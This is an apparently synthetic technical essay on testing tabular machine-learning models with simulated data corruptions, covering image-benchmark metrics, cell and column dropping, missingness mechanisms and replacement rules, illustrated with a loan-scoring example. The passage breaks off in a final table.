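# Synthetic corruptions of tabular data and what they show about deployed models

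## How image corruption benchmarks work and what changes with a table

A corruption test measures how much a trained model's predictions worsen on deliberately damaged inputs. Image recognition researchers gave the test its usual form, using blurred, noisy and fogged photographs. Others have since applied it to tables, which are the input for much of the automated prediction in finance and healthcare.

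Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model receives one row per applicant and returns a probability of repayment. One night the credit bureau that supplies the length of each applicant's credit history changes its file format, and from then on that column arrives empty. The case is hypothetical and the figures are invented:

| Monthly income (€) | Age (years) | Credit history (months) | Credit in use (%) | Employment | Repaid the loan |
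|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 41 | missing | 35 | salaried | yes |
| 1,850 | 27 | missing | 80 | self-employed | no |
| 4,100 | 58 | missing | 10 | retired | yes |

An empty column need not crash the system. Many models accept missing values directly, and for others the bank's software will often fill the gap with a default such as the column's average. The model keeps returning probabilities, and the bank finds out whether they have become worse only when the loans fall due, perhaps years later. A corruption test lets the bank find out sooner. The bank takes past applications with known outcomes, empties the same column, and compares the model's error with its error on the intact rows. Emptying a whole column is called a column drop, and emptying scattered cells is called a random drop.

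### Tables, models and where the damage goes

*Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, a survey by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the usual set-up, in which a table has N rows and d columns. Each row is one example, such as an applicant, and each column holds one attribute. Numerical columns contain quantities, such as income, and categorical columns contain values from a set of categories, such as types of employment. Each training row also has a label, which is the outcome the model must predict. In classification the label is a class, such as repaid or not repaid, and in regression it is a number.

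Much of the published work concerns two families of model, boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short sequence of tests on single columns, such as whether income is below 2,000. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations, and they were long the default choice for tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a large number of tables, often synthetic ones. To apply it to a new table, the user supplies labelled example rows as context together with the rows to predict, and the network returns predictions without further training.

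These networks now lead on standard benchmarks, where test and training rows come from the same distribution. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on one such model, reports that the ten best methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, are all either foundation models with default settings or heavily optimised systems that select and combine models automatically. But tuned ensembles of multilayer perceptrons (plain neural networks) still score highest on very large tables, and on data where the test rows come from a later period or an unseen group. Table size partly explains the later-period and unseen-group results, since TabPFN-3.5 matches its best rival on such data when tables have up to 100,000 rows.

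A corruption is a deliberate, rule-based change to a model's input data. In a corruption test, the tester changes the test rows and leaves the training rows as they were. Corrupting the training rows would instead test how well a learning method copes with poor data, and it would produce a new model each time. The bank's model is already trained and only the rows reaching it have changed, so the relevant test is to corrupt the test rows.

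Foundation models blur the line between training data and prediction-time input, because their labelled example rows serve as training data but enter the network at prediction time. Emptying the credit-history column in both the example rows and the rows to predict simulates a bank that never had the information, while emptying it only in the rows to predict simulates a bank whose data feed has just failed. The two tests can give quite different results, and readers can't tell which one was run from a description that mentions only "missing values".

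### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the format. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each image. Most types represent problems that occur in cameras and files. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each image gets a different pattern of fog. The network being tested should have been trained only on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions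 and ask anyone who does to say so.

They separate this kind of robustness from the adversarial kind, in which an attacker searches for a small change that fools one particular model. Adversarial robustness is a worst case. Corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is an image with label *y* drawn from the ordinary data distribution 𝒟, and *c* is a corruption drawn from a set *C*. The probability of drawing each corruption is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world.

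The benchmark's score works with error rates. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that *f* misclassifies under corruption type *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error of *f* on that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

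The benchmark divides a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of images in fog and 56.5% under altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. Without the division, fog would therefore weigh more in the total.

On fog, AlexNet's five error rates add up to 5 × 81.9 = 409.5 percentage points. Those of ResNet-50, a later network, add up to about 270, a mean error of 54%. ResNet-50's corruption error on fog is therefore 270 / 409.5 = 0.66, which the benchmark reports as 66. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness and 89 on the blur of frosted glass, and its average over all 15 corruption types, the mCE, is 76.7.

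An mCE of 76.7 does not by itself show that ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet, because ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. For fog this gives (54.1 − 23.9) / (81.9 − 43.5) = 0.79, which reduces ResNet-50's advantage. Across all 15 corruption types, its relative score is 105.0, which means that corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. Any table test needs the same caution, since a model can look robust merely because it was accurate to begin with.

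The ImageNet-C format is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a method for making image networks more robust, reports mCE on the 15 corruption types at five severities, along with results on two newer sets of 10 and 12 further corruptions. Researchers have also applied the format to tables with little change in structure. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), on detecting anomalies in tables, includes a suite that adds Gaussian noise to numerical columns, removes values at a chosen rate, multiplies selected columns by a drift factor, and replaces categories with "unknown" or a random other category. As in ImageNet-C, the suite applies these corruptions only at test time and at several severities.

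### Five assumptions behind the format

A score from a tabular corruption suite deserves the trust people place in image benchmarks only if the same five conditions hold: the corruption leaves the correct label unchanged, the same operation makes sense for every input, severity has a common scale, the tested model has not trained on the corruption, and the score is informative about performance under real conditions.

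A tester can count a changed prediction as an error only if the corruption leaves the correct label unchanged. Mu and Gilmer (2019) designed *MNIST-C*, a corruption benchmark built from handwritten digits, so that a person should still perceive the same digit, and they checked this by looking at the images. Even with images, corruptions do not always preserve the label. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define a corruption as a change that preserves the content of the input, but one of their examples is a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with noise until it resembles an 8.

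In a table, changing one cell can change the correct label. If an income of 4,100 becomes 410, the row describes a different applicant, and refusing that applicant a loan may be correct. Deleting the income doesn't change the label, because the applicant's repayment history is the same, but the row may no longer contain enough information for any model to predict whether the applicant repaid.

People also can't reliably check a table row for corruption by eye. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, studied how a loan applicant might falsify a form without arousing suspicion. They point out that most people can tell whether a picture looks altered, whereas judging a table row takes expert knowledge. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that people notice a changed value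 in a table more easily than a changed image, and illustrates this with two diabetes records. Both can be right, because a changed value is easy to spot when the original record is alongside, but a bank that receives a damaged row has no original to compare it with.

An image corruption can apply one operation to every input because every pixel is a brightness on a fixed range. *Attention versus Contrastive Learning of Tabular Data* (2024) notes that researchers generally treat pixel space as homogeneous, while the columns of a table differ in scale and distribution. Adding 50 to every cell of the loan table would barely change the incomes, would raise the 58-year-old's age to 108, and would be undefined for the employment column. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, but table columns have no meaningful neighbours because, as Jiang and colleagues note, their order has no meaning. However,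 *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, observes that many tables do have an underlying spatial structure, for instance those with longitude and latitude or with readings from a grid of sensors.

A common severity scale is already somewhat approximate for images, as AlexNet's very different error rates in fog and under altered brightness show. But the designer of an image benchmark can at least increase the corruption and look at the result, or ask others to look. For *LAION-C*, a successor to ImageNet-C, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory. They set the top intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could do no better than guess.

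Removing 10% of the values does a fairly stable amount of damage to a photograph because the surrounding pixels largely reveal the missing ones. Tables can have similar redundancy between columns, which need not be adjacent. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) describes correlated groups of columns as common in real tables and suggests that a foundation model may infer a missing input from relationships elsewhere in the table. Jiang and colleagues list the lack of such redundancy among the basic difficulties of tables, which is therefore somewhat too strong as a general rule. But some tables have more redundancy than others, so removing 10% of the values could be harmless or ruinous depending on the table.

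Mu and Gilmer measured what happens when a model has trained on the corruptions. A network trained on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy across their 31 candidate corruptions. Training on 30 of them and testing on the one left out raised this only to 91.7%, while training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, so the higher figure mostly reflects familiarity with the test corruptions. The assumption that a model has not seen these corruptions in training has since weakened for images as well. Li and colleagues found that huge image datasets scraped from the web already contain pictures with the blur, noise and compression of ImageNet-C, so a high score may reflect exposure rather than an ability to generalise.

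With tables the problem is more direct, because developers deliberately put the corruption into the training data. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that half of the synthetic tables used to train the Seldon models have missing cells, often jointly over groups of columns. The tables cover all three standard patterns, in which missingness depends on nothing in the data, on observed values only, or on unobserved values. *TabMosaic* (2026) hides up to 20% of cells in the context rows under the same three patterns. Prior Labs build an indicator of missingness into the encoding of every cell. Boosted trees may also have been trained with missing cells, if their training table had any. Testing a model on missing cells it was trained to handle is not a good test of robustness to the unexpected. This matters less to the bank, which wants to know how its model handles an empty column and has little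 reason to care where the model learned to do so.

How well the score reflects real conditions depends first on the weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions at their real-world frequency, but the mCE weights all 15 types equally. For photographs, the listed corruptions are at least mostly familiar events. Faults in a table come from the systems of the organisation that keeps it. For example, a supplier changes a file, or a redesigned form asks for yearly instead of monthly income. How often such faults occur, and in which columns, will differ between organisations. Tables also change without any fault, through natural shifts such as a new year or a new hospital, and synthetic corruptions may or may not resemble those shifts.

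Testers want corruptions that are realistic but that the model has never seen. These goals conflict, because whatever is common in the world tends to turn up in training data. For images, Li and colleagues gave up realism. Their six distortions, which include mosaics of small pictures and a checkerboard of brightness, are deliberately artificial so that they will be rare even in web-scale collections. Missing cells, by contrast, are about the most realistic corruption a tester can apply to a table, and so are among the least likely to be new to the model.

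## Choosing which cells to remove

A tester simulating missing data must choose which cells to empty. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) define two simple rules for this in *AdapTable*, random drop and column drop. They used both rules to test a method of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model or its outputs using unlabelled test data.

### Random drop and column drop

Write $x_{ij}$ for the value in row *i* and column *j* of a test table with *D* columns. Random drop makes a separate random choice for every cell:

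$$m_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.2), \qquad x_{ij} \leftarrow (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\bar{x}_{j}$$

The mask $m_{ij}$ equals 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, independently of all other cells. A cell with mask 1 receives $\bar{x}_j$, and the other cells keep their values. Kim and colleagues use a marginal draw for $\bar{x}_j$, which is a value taken at random from the same column of the training data, but the masks work the same way with any other filling. Column drop uses the same formula but draws a single mask $m_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.2)$ for each column and applies it to every test row.

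Here is one possible draw of each on four invented loan applicants, with × for a removed value:

| Random drop | Income | Age | Credit history | Credit in use | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 2,900 | × | 96 | 35 | salaried |
| Applicant 2 | 1,850 | 27 | 14 | 80 | self-employed |
| Applicant 3 | × | 58 | 310 | × | retired |
| Applicant 4 | 2,400 | 33 | 60 | 55 | × |

| Column drop | Income | Age | Credit history | Credit in use | Employment |
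|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 2,900 | 41 | × | 35 | salaried |
| Applicant 2 | 1,850 | 27 | × | 80 | self-employed |
| Applicant 3 | 4,100 | 58 | × | 10 | retired |
| Applicant 4 | 2,400 | 33 | × | 55 | salaried |

Both draws remove 4 of the 20 cells, which is also the long-run average for both rules. But a rate of 0.2 produces quite different tests depending on the rule and the number of columns.

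Under random drop, a row escapes untouched only if all *D* of its masks are 0, which has probability $0.8^D$. Under column drop, the same formula gives the chance that the draw hits no column at all, so that the supposedly corrupted table is identical to the clean one. Kim and colleagues applied their corruptions to three datasets, on elevated blood lead in children, repayment of home-equity credit (HELOC) and voting in US presidential elections:

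| Dataset | Columns | Average gaps per row | $0.8^D$ | Standard deviation of the share of cells that column drop removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | 7 | 1.4 | 21% | 15 points |
| HELOC | 22 | 4.4 | 0.7% | 9 points |
| Voting | 54 | 10.8 | 0.0006% | 5 points |

Random drop leaves intact about a fifth of the Childhood Lead rows, about 50 of HELOC's 6,914 test rows, and on average fewer than one of Voting's 21,231. Column drop on Childhood Lead removes nothing in about one draw out of five. The last column of the table follows from the variance of a Bernoulli variable, which gives a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{D}$ for column drop. For random drop it is $0.4/\sqrt{nD}$, where *n* is the number of rows. On HELOC that is 0.1 percentage points, so every draw removes almost exactly 20% of the cells.

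Averaged over many draws, however, the two rules reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount, provided that the model predicts each row separately. Within any one row, each column has an independent 20% chance of losing its value under either rule, so the chance of a correct prediction is the same. (A method such as AdapTable, which uses a whole batch of test rows at once, may respond differently to a column that is missing everywhere.) The spread between draws does differ. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on intact rows and 70% accurate without the credit history, and that no other column matters. Random drop then gives about 82% in every draw, while column drop gives 85% in four draws out of five and 70% in the fifth. If the bank's columns fail as a whole, it will therefore never see the 82% accuracy that random drop gives.

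An average over only a few random draws may be inaccurate. Kim and colleagues average their main results over three random repetitions. If each repetition draws the columns afresh, and each column has a 20% chance of removal, the most important column is kept in all three with probability $0.8^3 = 0.51$. The test then doesn't measure how the model performs without the column it depends on most. It takes 14 draws to bring that probability below 5%. With seven columns, there is also a 51% chance that at least one of three draws removes nothing.

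In *SubTab*, Uçar, Hajiramezanali and Edwards (2021) trained networks on tables with noise added to random cells in each row, to random columns, or to a block of neighbouring columns. One type of noise replaces a value with another from the same column, so a network trained this way has already been trained on something very close to random drop and column drop. Kim and colleagues' tests do not include a block of neighbouring columns. Adding one would be useful where columns from the same supplier are side by side, since a failed delivery would empty all of them together.

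### Removing columns in a chosen order

If the results for individual columns matter more than their average, the tester can remove columns systematically. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, a benchmark for models that lose columns after training, use four schemes, which answer different questions:

| What the tester removes | Question it answers | Tests needed for *D* columns |
|---|---|---|
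| Each column alone | Which single failure would do the most harm? | *D* |
| The most relevant columns first | How quickly can performance collapse as failures add up? | *D* |
| The least relevant columns first | How many columns could the model do without? | *D* |
| Many subsets of a given size | What loss should one expect when some number of columns fail and nobody knows which? | up to 10,000 for each size |

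Removing each column alone shows the bank which data supplier it most needs to monitor. Removing the least relevant columns first helps it make purchasing decisions, such as whether it could cancel a data subscription.

Averaging over subsets of columns is exact only for narrow tables. Cheng and colleagues test every subset of a given size if there are at most 10,000, and otherwise a sample of 10,000. One of their datasets has 8 columns, so there are only 70 ways to remove half of them. Another has 54 columns and nearly two quadrillion ways, so the sample gives a good estimate of the average loss but will almost certainly miss the worst combination.

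The ordered schemes need a measure of relevance. Cheng and colleagues rank columns by the strength of their Pearson correlation, a measure of straight-line association. They also considered Spearman's rank correlation, mutual information and SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of column pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. They report values between 0.49 and 0.61 and describe the agreement as high. But at a τ of 0.5, two rankings disagree on a quarter of all pairs, so which columns count as "most relevant" depends somewhat on the measure.

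Pearson correlation has two further weaknesses here. It can rank a column low when both very low and very high values indicate danger, as with many blood tests. It also describes only the data, and the model under test may rely on other columns. A tester can avoid both problems by removing each column alone and ranking the columns by how much worse the model then performs.

Ranking columns by the effect of removing each one alone fails when columns duplicate each other. If a table holds both monthly and yearly income, removing either one may have little effect on the model's performance, while removing both eliminates the information entirely. Both columns would therefore rank near the bottom, and a test that starts with the least relevant columns would remove both early. So removing the most relevant columns first does not guarantee the worst case. With 7 columns, a tester can find the worst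 case by trying all 127 non-empty subsets, but with 22 there are about 4.2 million.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

All the rules so far ignore the values in the row, but real gaps often depend on them. The standard vocabulary goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which covers when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. In Rubin's theory, every data point has some probability of being missing, and missing-data problems fall into three categories according to what that probability depends on (textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*). Let *M* stand for the pattern of gaps, $X_{obs}$ for the observed values and $X_{mis}$ for the missing ones.

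- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** $P(M \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis}) = P(M)$. The gaps depend on nothing in the data. For example, a laboratory drops the occasional blood sample, no matter whose it is.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** $P(M \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis}) = P(M \mid X_{obs})$. The gaps depend only on observed values. For example, a clinic measures cholesterol in all patients over 50 and in few younger ones, and it records everyone's age.
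- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the gaps depend on unobserved values even after one takes the observed values into account. For example, loan applicants with heavy debts leave the question about debts blank.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the clinic's gaps follow a clear rule.

Random drop and column drop are both MCAR by construction, since their masks come from a random number generator that takes no input from the table. Tests of this kind are still common. *Data Language Models* (2026), which introduces a tabular foundation model, measures the model's predictions on 15 datasets with 0 to 70% of the test values missing, always completely at random. It uses MAR and MNAR gaps only in a separate benchmark of how well the model reconstructs missing values.

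For example, a doctor who thinks a patient looks well may not order a blood test. The medical record has no column for how the patient looked, so the missing result is MNAR, and it contains information about the outcome. In *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge*, a study of emergency department patients, 188 (13%) of the 1,402 patients with a normal platelet count died within 90 days, compared with 87 (6%) of the 1,576 without a platelet count. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern among 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale, where higher classes mean sicker patients, had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1.

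A model trained on such records can learn that a missing platelet count is a good sign. Random drop breaks this association because it also deletes counts from very ill patients. Of the 71 emergency patients with a high platelet count, 26 (37%) died. If random drop deleted their counts, a model that used only this column would give them the same 6% risk as unmeasured patients. The test would overstate the harm from missing counts, since counts missing for the hospital's usual reasons would not cause this error.

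An MCAR test can also understate the harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a model uses a single column, the share of available credit in use. Of the 200 heavy users 120 default, and of the other 800 only 40 do. The model predicts default for heavy users and repayment for everyone else. Where the value is missing, the bank's software fills in the most common category, so the model predicts repayment. Now let 200 values go missing, either completely at random or mostly among heavy users:

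| Test table | Gaps among heavy users | Gaps among others | Accuracy | Defaulters caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 120 of 160 |
| MCAR gaps | 40 | 160 | 87.2% | 96 of 160 |
| MNAR gaps | 150 | 50 | 85.0% | 30 of 160 |

In both damaged tables, 20% of values are missing, but the MNAR gaps reduce accuracy nearly four times as much as the random ones, and the share of defaulters the model catches falls from three-quarters to less than one in five. A bank that ran only the random test would conclude that this column hardly needs protecting.

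### Removing values according to what they are

A tester who starts from complete rows can simulate MNAR gaps easily, because the values are still there when the decision to delete them is made. Sabella, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *QuAIL*, publish formulas for this. For a numerical column, the probability that a value *x* goes missing grows with its distance from the median:

$$P(\text{missing} \mid x) = \min\left(0.5,\; \frac{|x - \text{median}| \cdot p}{2 \cdot \text{IQR}}\right)$$

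Here *p* is the column's corruption rate, and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. Take a column of incomes with a median of 2,600, an IQR of 1,500 and *p* = 0.4. The probability of going missing is 0 for an income of 2,600, 0.2 for one of 4,100, and the maximum of 0.5 for one of 7,100. For a categorical column the probability is $p\,(1 - f(c))$, where *f(c)* is the frequency of category *c*. With *p* = 0.4, a category that covers 70% of rows goes missing 12% of the time, and one that covers 10% of rows goes missing 36% of the time.

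Sabella and colleagues also have a purely random mode, in which 30% of the corrupted cells in a column lose their values and the rest receive noise or a wrong category. For a normally distributed column, the MNAR formula removes nearly the same number, about 0.3*p* of the values. The modes therefore differ in which values they remove from such columns but hardly in how many, which makes the comparison fairly clean with respect to missing values. Corruption rates also vary between columns, with about 6% of columns at 40% and more than half at only 5%. This is arguably more realistic than a single rate of 20%, because some sources in real tables are much less reliable than others.

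QuAIL applies all this damage to the training data and keeps the test data clean, so we can learn little from its results about a finished model like the bank's. But a tester could apply the same formulas to test rows.

It is hard to know which formula is realistic. Deleting extreme values is only one kind of MNAR. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduces MissBench, a benchmark of methods for reconstructing missing values, which has one MCAR pattern, one MAR pattern and nine MNAR patterns. An organisation cannot determine from its own records which pattern applies. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing values under MNAR can have a different distribution from the observed ones, and that this distribution cannot be inferred from the data without further assumptions. The paper also describes gaps that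 cause other gaps, as when a person skips the question about smoking and so leaves the number of cigarettes per day undefined. Independent masks like those of random drop will rarely reproduce such groups of gaps. It therefore seems better to run several plausible patterns than to pick one.

The choice of which cells to remove can change which method looks best. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) compared standard ways of filling gaps with a network that learns to fill them in ways that help prediction. After training with MCAR gaps, the network beat the best standard method in 80% of comparisons when the test gaps were MNAR, but in only 24% when they were MAR. Salvador and colleagues attribute the 80% result to MNAR test gaps being harder, which leaves more room for improvement. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because the network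 also beat the best standard method in 80% of comparisons when it was trained with MNAR gaps and tested on MCAR gaps, a change they consider easier.

### When missingness changes between training and use

A model may be trained on a table with missing values and then, once deployed, receive rows with a different pattern of missing values. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, call this missingness shift. They define it as a change only in the process that hides values, while the distribution of complete inputs and outcomes stays the same.

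Their motivating case comes from a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Only 40.5% of the 121,329 adults it had tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination tag in their records, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share of tagged patients would rise suddenly, even though nobody's health had changed.

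These gaps are invisible because an unreported vaccination looks the same as no vaccination. Zhou and colleagues show that when a table does mark its gaps, and the gaps are MCAR or depend only on columns that are always complete, the best possible prediction for a given row, marks included, is the same before and after the shift. A trained model can still fail if it saw few or no rows with gaps in training. The bank's model could fail this way if the credit history was always complete in its training data.

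If the gaps are unmarked, a model can do worse than one that ignores its inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to a column drop in which zeros replace the lost values. Let $X_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_Y$ be independent standard normal variables, and let

$$X_2 = -3X_1 + \nu_2, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \nu_Y$$

The coefficients here are one of many choices that fit the general formula. The best model on complete data predicts $3X_1 + X_2$. The $X_1$ terms in this sum cancel, so the outcome is $\nu_2 + \nu_Y$, which has a variance of 2. Always guessing the mean therefore gives a mean squared error of 2. If $X_1$ is recorded as zero in every row, the model predicts $X_2$ alone. Its error is then $3X_1 + \nu_Y$, and its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, five times that of the constant guess. Larger coefficients can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The error is this large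 because the model used $X_1$ to correct $X_2$ and still gives $X_2$ its full weight when the correction is missing.

On less contrived data the effect was much smaller. Zhou and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from the columns of three real tables, then hid values at different rates in training and deployment. On one table, from a bank, an unadjusted linear model had a mean squared error of 0.48 times the variance of the outcome, against 0.43 for one trained on data from the deployment setting. Missingness rates in this experiment went as high as 90%.

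Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict deaths in intensive care at one hospital with a model from another. Their corrections for missingness shift made the ranking of patients worse. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.59 to 0.54 or 0.56, depending on the correction. They suggest that the hospitals differed in more than their missing data, and that doctors may have chosen tests according to the patient's condition. Either would violate the method's assumptions, and both seem likely in most real comparisons between hospitals.

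Their arithmetic is useful for designing a test all the same. If a share $m_s$ of a column is missing in training and the tester expects a share $m_t$ in use, the tester should remove a further share

$$r = \frac{m_t - m_s}{1 - m_s}$$

of the remaining values. For example, random drop at 0.2 on a column that is already 10% empty leaves it 28% empty, since (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.2. The formula also shows a limit of all tests that work by removal. When missingness falls, as it would with the new intake form, *r* is negative, and the tester would have to restore values that nobody has. Yet more complete data can also harm a model. If 80% of the provider's patients were in fact vaccinated, then two-thirds of those without a tag were vaccinated too, and a model trained on these records has learned what to expect from that mixed group. After the form changes, patients without a tag are nearly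 all unvaccinated.

Introducing a model can change which values are missing. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* considers models that use the absence of a measurement, such as cholesterol, as a predictor. If such a model runs unseen inside the hospital's software, doctors will probably keep ordering tests as before. If it is a score chart that lists its predictors, they may start to order cholesterol tests differently, which would change what a missing result means. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) finds that models that use the pattern of missing values can give consistent predictions even under MNAR, while common methods that ignore the pattern generally need MAR. It advises developers to weigh this advantage against the risk that the pattern will change after deployment. For models that use the pattern, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing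 Longitudinal Data* recommends continual monitoring and revision, because both patient data and doctors' reasons for ordering tests change quickly.

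## Choosing what the model sees in place of a removed value

Kim and colleagues replace each "dropped" value with a marginal draw, which leaves no sign of a gap. If a 27-year-old applicant loses a credit history of 14 months, the model may receive 310 months instead, and nothing in the input shows that this number belongs to somebody else. The test therefore simulates false data, which a model may handle better or worse than missing data.

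The formula for column drop also allows two tests. A tester can draw one value for the whole column, so that every applicant gets the same credit history, or draw a new value for each row, which scrambles the column. If the model predicts each row separately, both tests give the same average accuracy, as random drop and column drop do. But accuracy varies more between repetitions with a single draw, because every applicant's credit history might be 14 months in one repetition and 310 in the next.

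The result also depends on whether the tester replaces values before or after encoding them. Kim and colleagues encode each categorical column as a set of 0/1 columns, one per category. A tester who replaces values after this step, one 0/1 column at a time, can create a record of an applicant who is both salaried and retired.

### Five replacement rules

Besides the marginal draw, testers have four common options. The table applies all five to the 27-year-old, using invented numbers:

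| Replacement rule | What the tester does | Credit history the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | Copies the value from a random training row | 310 |
| Mean or most frequent value | Uses the training average, or the commonest category in a categorical column | 120 |
| Conditional draw | Estimates how credit history depends on the other columns, then draws a value typical of similar applicants | 22 |
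| Missing marker | Leaves the cell empty and lets the model deal with it | missing |
| Retraining without the column | Deletes the column from the training and test tables and fits a new model | no such column |

Retraining produces a different model, so it cannot test the deployed one, but it is a useful comparison. A conditional draw needs a second model to predict the missing column from the others, and poor predictions can make the test results misleading.

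The effect of a missing marker depends on the model. XGBoost, for example, gives every split in its trees a default branch for missing values and learns its direction from the training data. Suppose a split sends applicants with less than 24 months of credit history left and all others right. In the training data, 30 applicants go left, of whom 15 defaulted, and 50 go right, of whom 5 defaulted. Another 20 have no recorded history, and 2 of them defaulted. XGBoost tries these 20 on each side and keeps the better fit. In a simplified version that minimises squared error, the total error is 15.7 with them on the left and 13.8 with them on the right. The default branch therefore goes right, and the trained model treats a missing history at this split like one of 24 months or more.

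If a column had no missing values in training, the training data give no basis for choosing which branch a missing value should take, so the software uses a fixed default. Cheng and colleagues list the default as the left branch for XGBoost and LightGBM, and say that CatBoost treats a missing value like the column's minimum. Under either rule, an empty credit-history column could lead the model to treat every applicant as new to credit.

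### How much a marginal draw changes

A marginal draw sometimes puts back the value that was there before. Suppose a categorical column contains category *k* with frequency $p_k$, in both the training and the test data. A cell holds category *k* with probability $p_k$, and the draw independently returns *k* with the same probability. The chance that the value changes is therefore

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

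In a binary column with an even split, the chance that a value drawn at random from the column differs from the one it replaces is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so a 20% drop alters only 10% of the cells. If one of the two values has a frequency of 5%, the chance is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095, and a 20% drop alters 1.9%. In a numerical column with few repeated values, a 20% drop alters almost the full 20%.

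The same nominal rate therefore changes a smaller share of cells in some tables than in others. In Kim and colleagues' data, 20 of the 22 HELOC columns are numerical, while 46 of the 54 Voting columns are categorical. If all 46 were binary and evenly split, a 20% drop would change only about 11.5% of the Voting cells.

Replacing removed values can change few cells overall but still corrupt much of a rare category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a past bankruptcy, and 20% of the values are removed at random and replaced with random draws from the column. About 10 of the applicants with a bankruptcy lose their value, and on average 9.5 of them are then recorded as having none. About 190 of the others also lose theirs, and on average 9.5 of them are recorded as having a bankruptcy they never had. Only 1.9% of the cells have changed, but 19% of the recorded bankruptcies are now false. Filling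 with the most frequent value would instead remove about 10 true bankruptcies and add no false ones.

For a numerical column with variance σ², the average squared difference between the true value and a marginal draw is 2σ², because the two vary independently. If the mean is used instead, the average squared difference is only σ². A linear model's error rises in proportion to these differences. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that a marginal draw raises the mean squared error of a least-squares model by 2β²σ² on average, where β is the column's coefficient. For a conditional draw, σ² in this formula is replaced by the variance that remains once the other columns are known. Retraining without the column raises the error half as much as a conditional draw, apart from a small estimation error.

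The earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, $Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \nu_Y$ with $X_2 = -3X_1 + \nu_2$, shows how far apart the rules can be. Knowing $X_2$ reduces the variance of $X_1$ from 1 to 0.1. The model predicts $3X_1 + X_2$, and the tester removes $X_1$:

| What happens to $X_1$ | Calculation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.0 |
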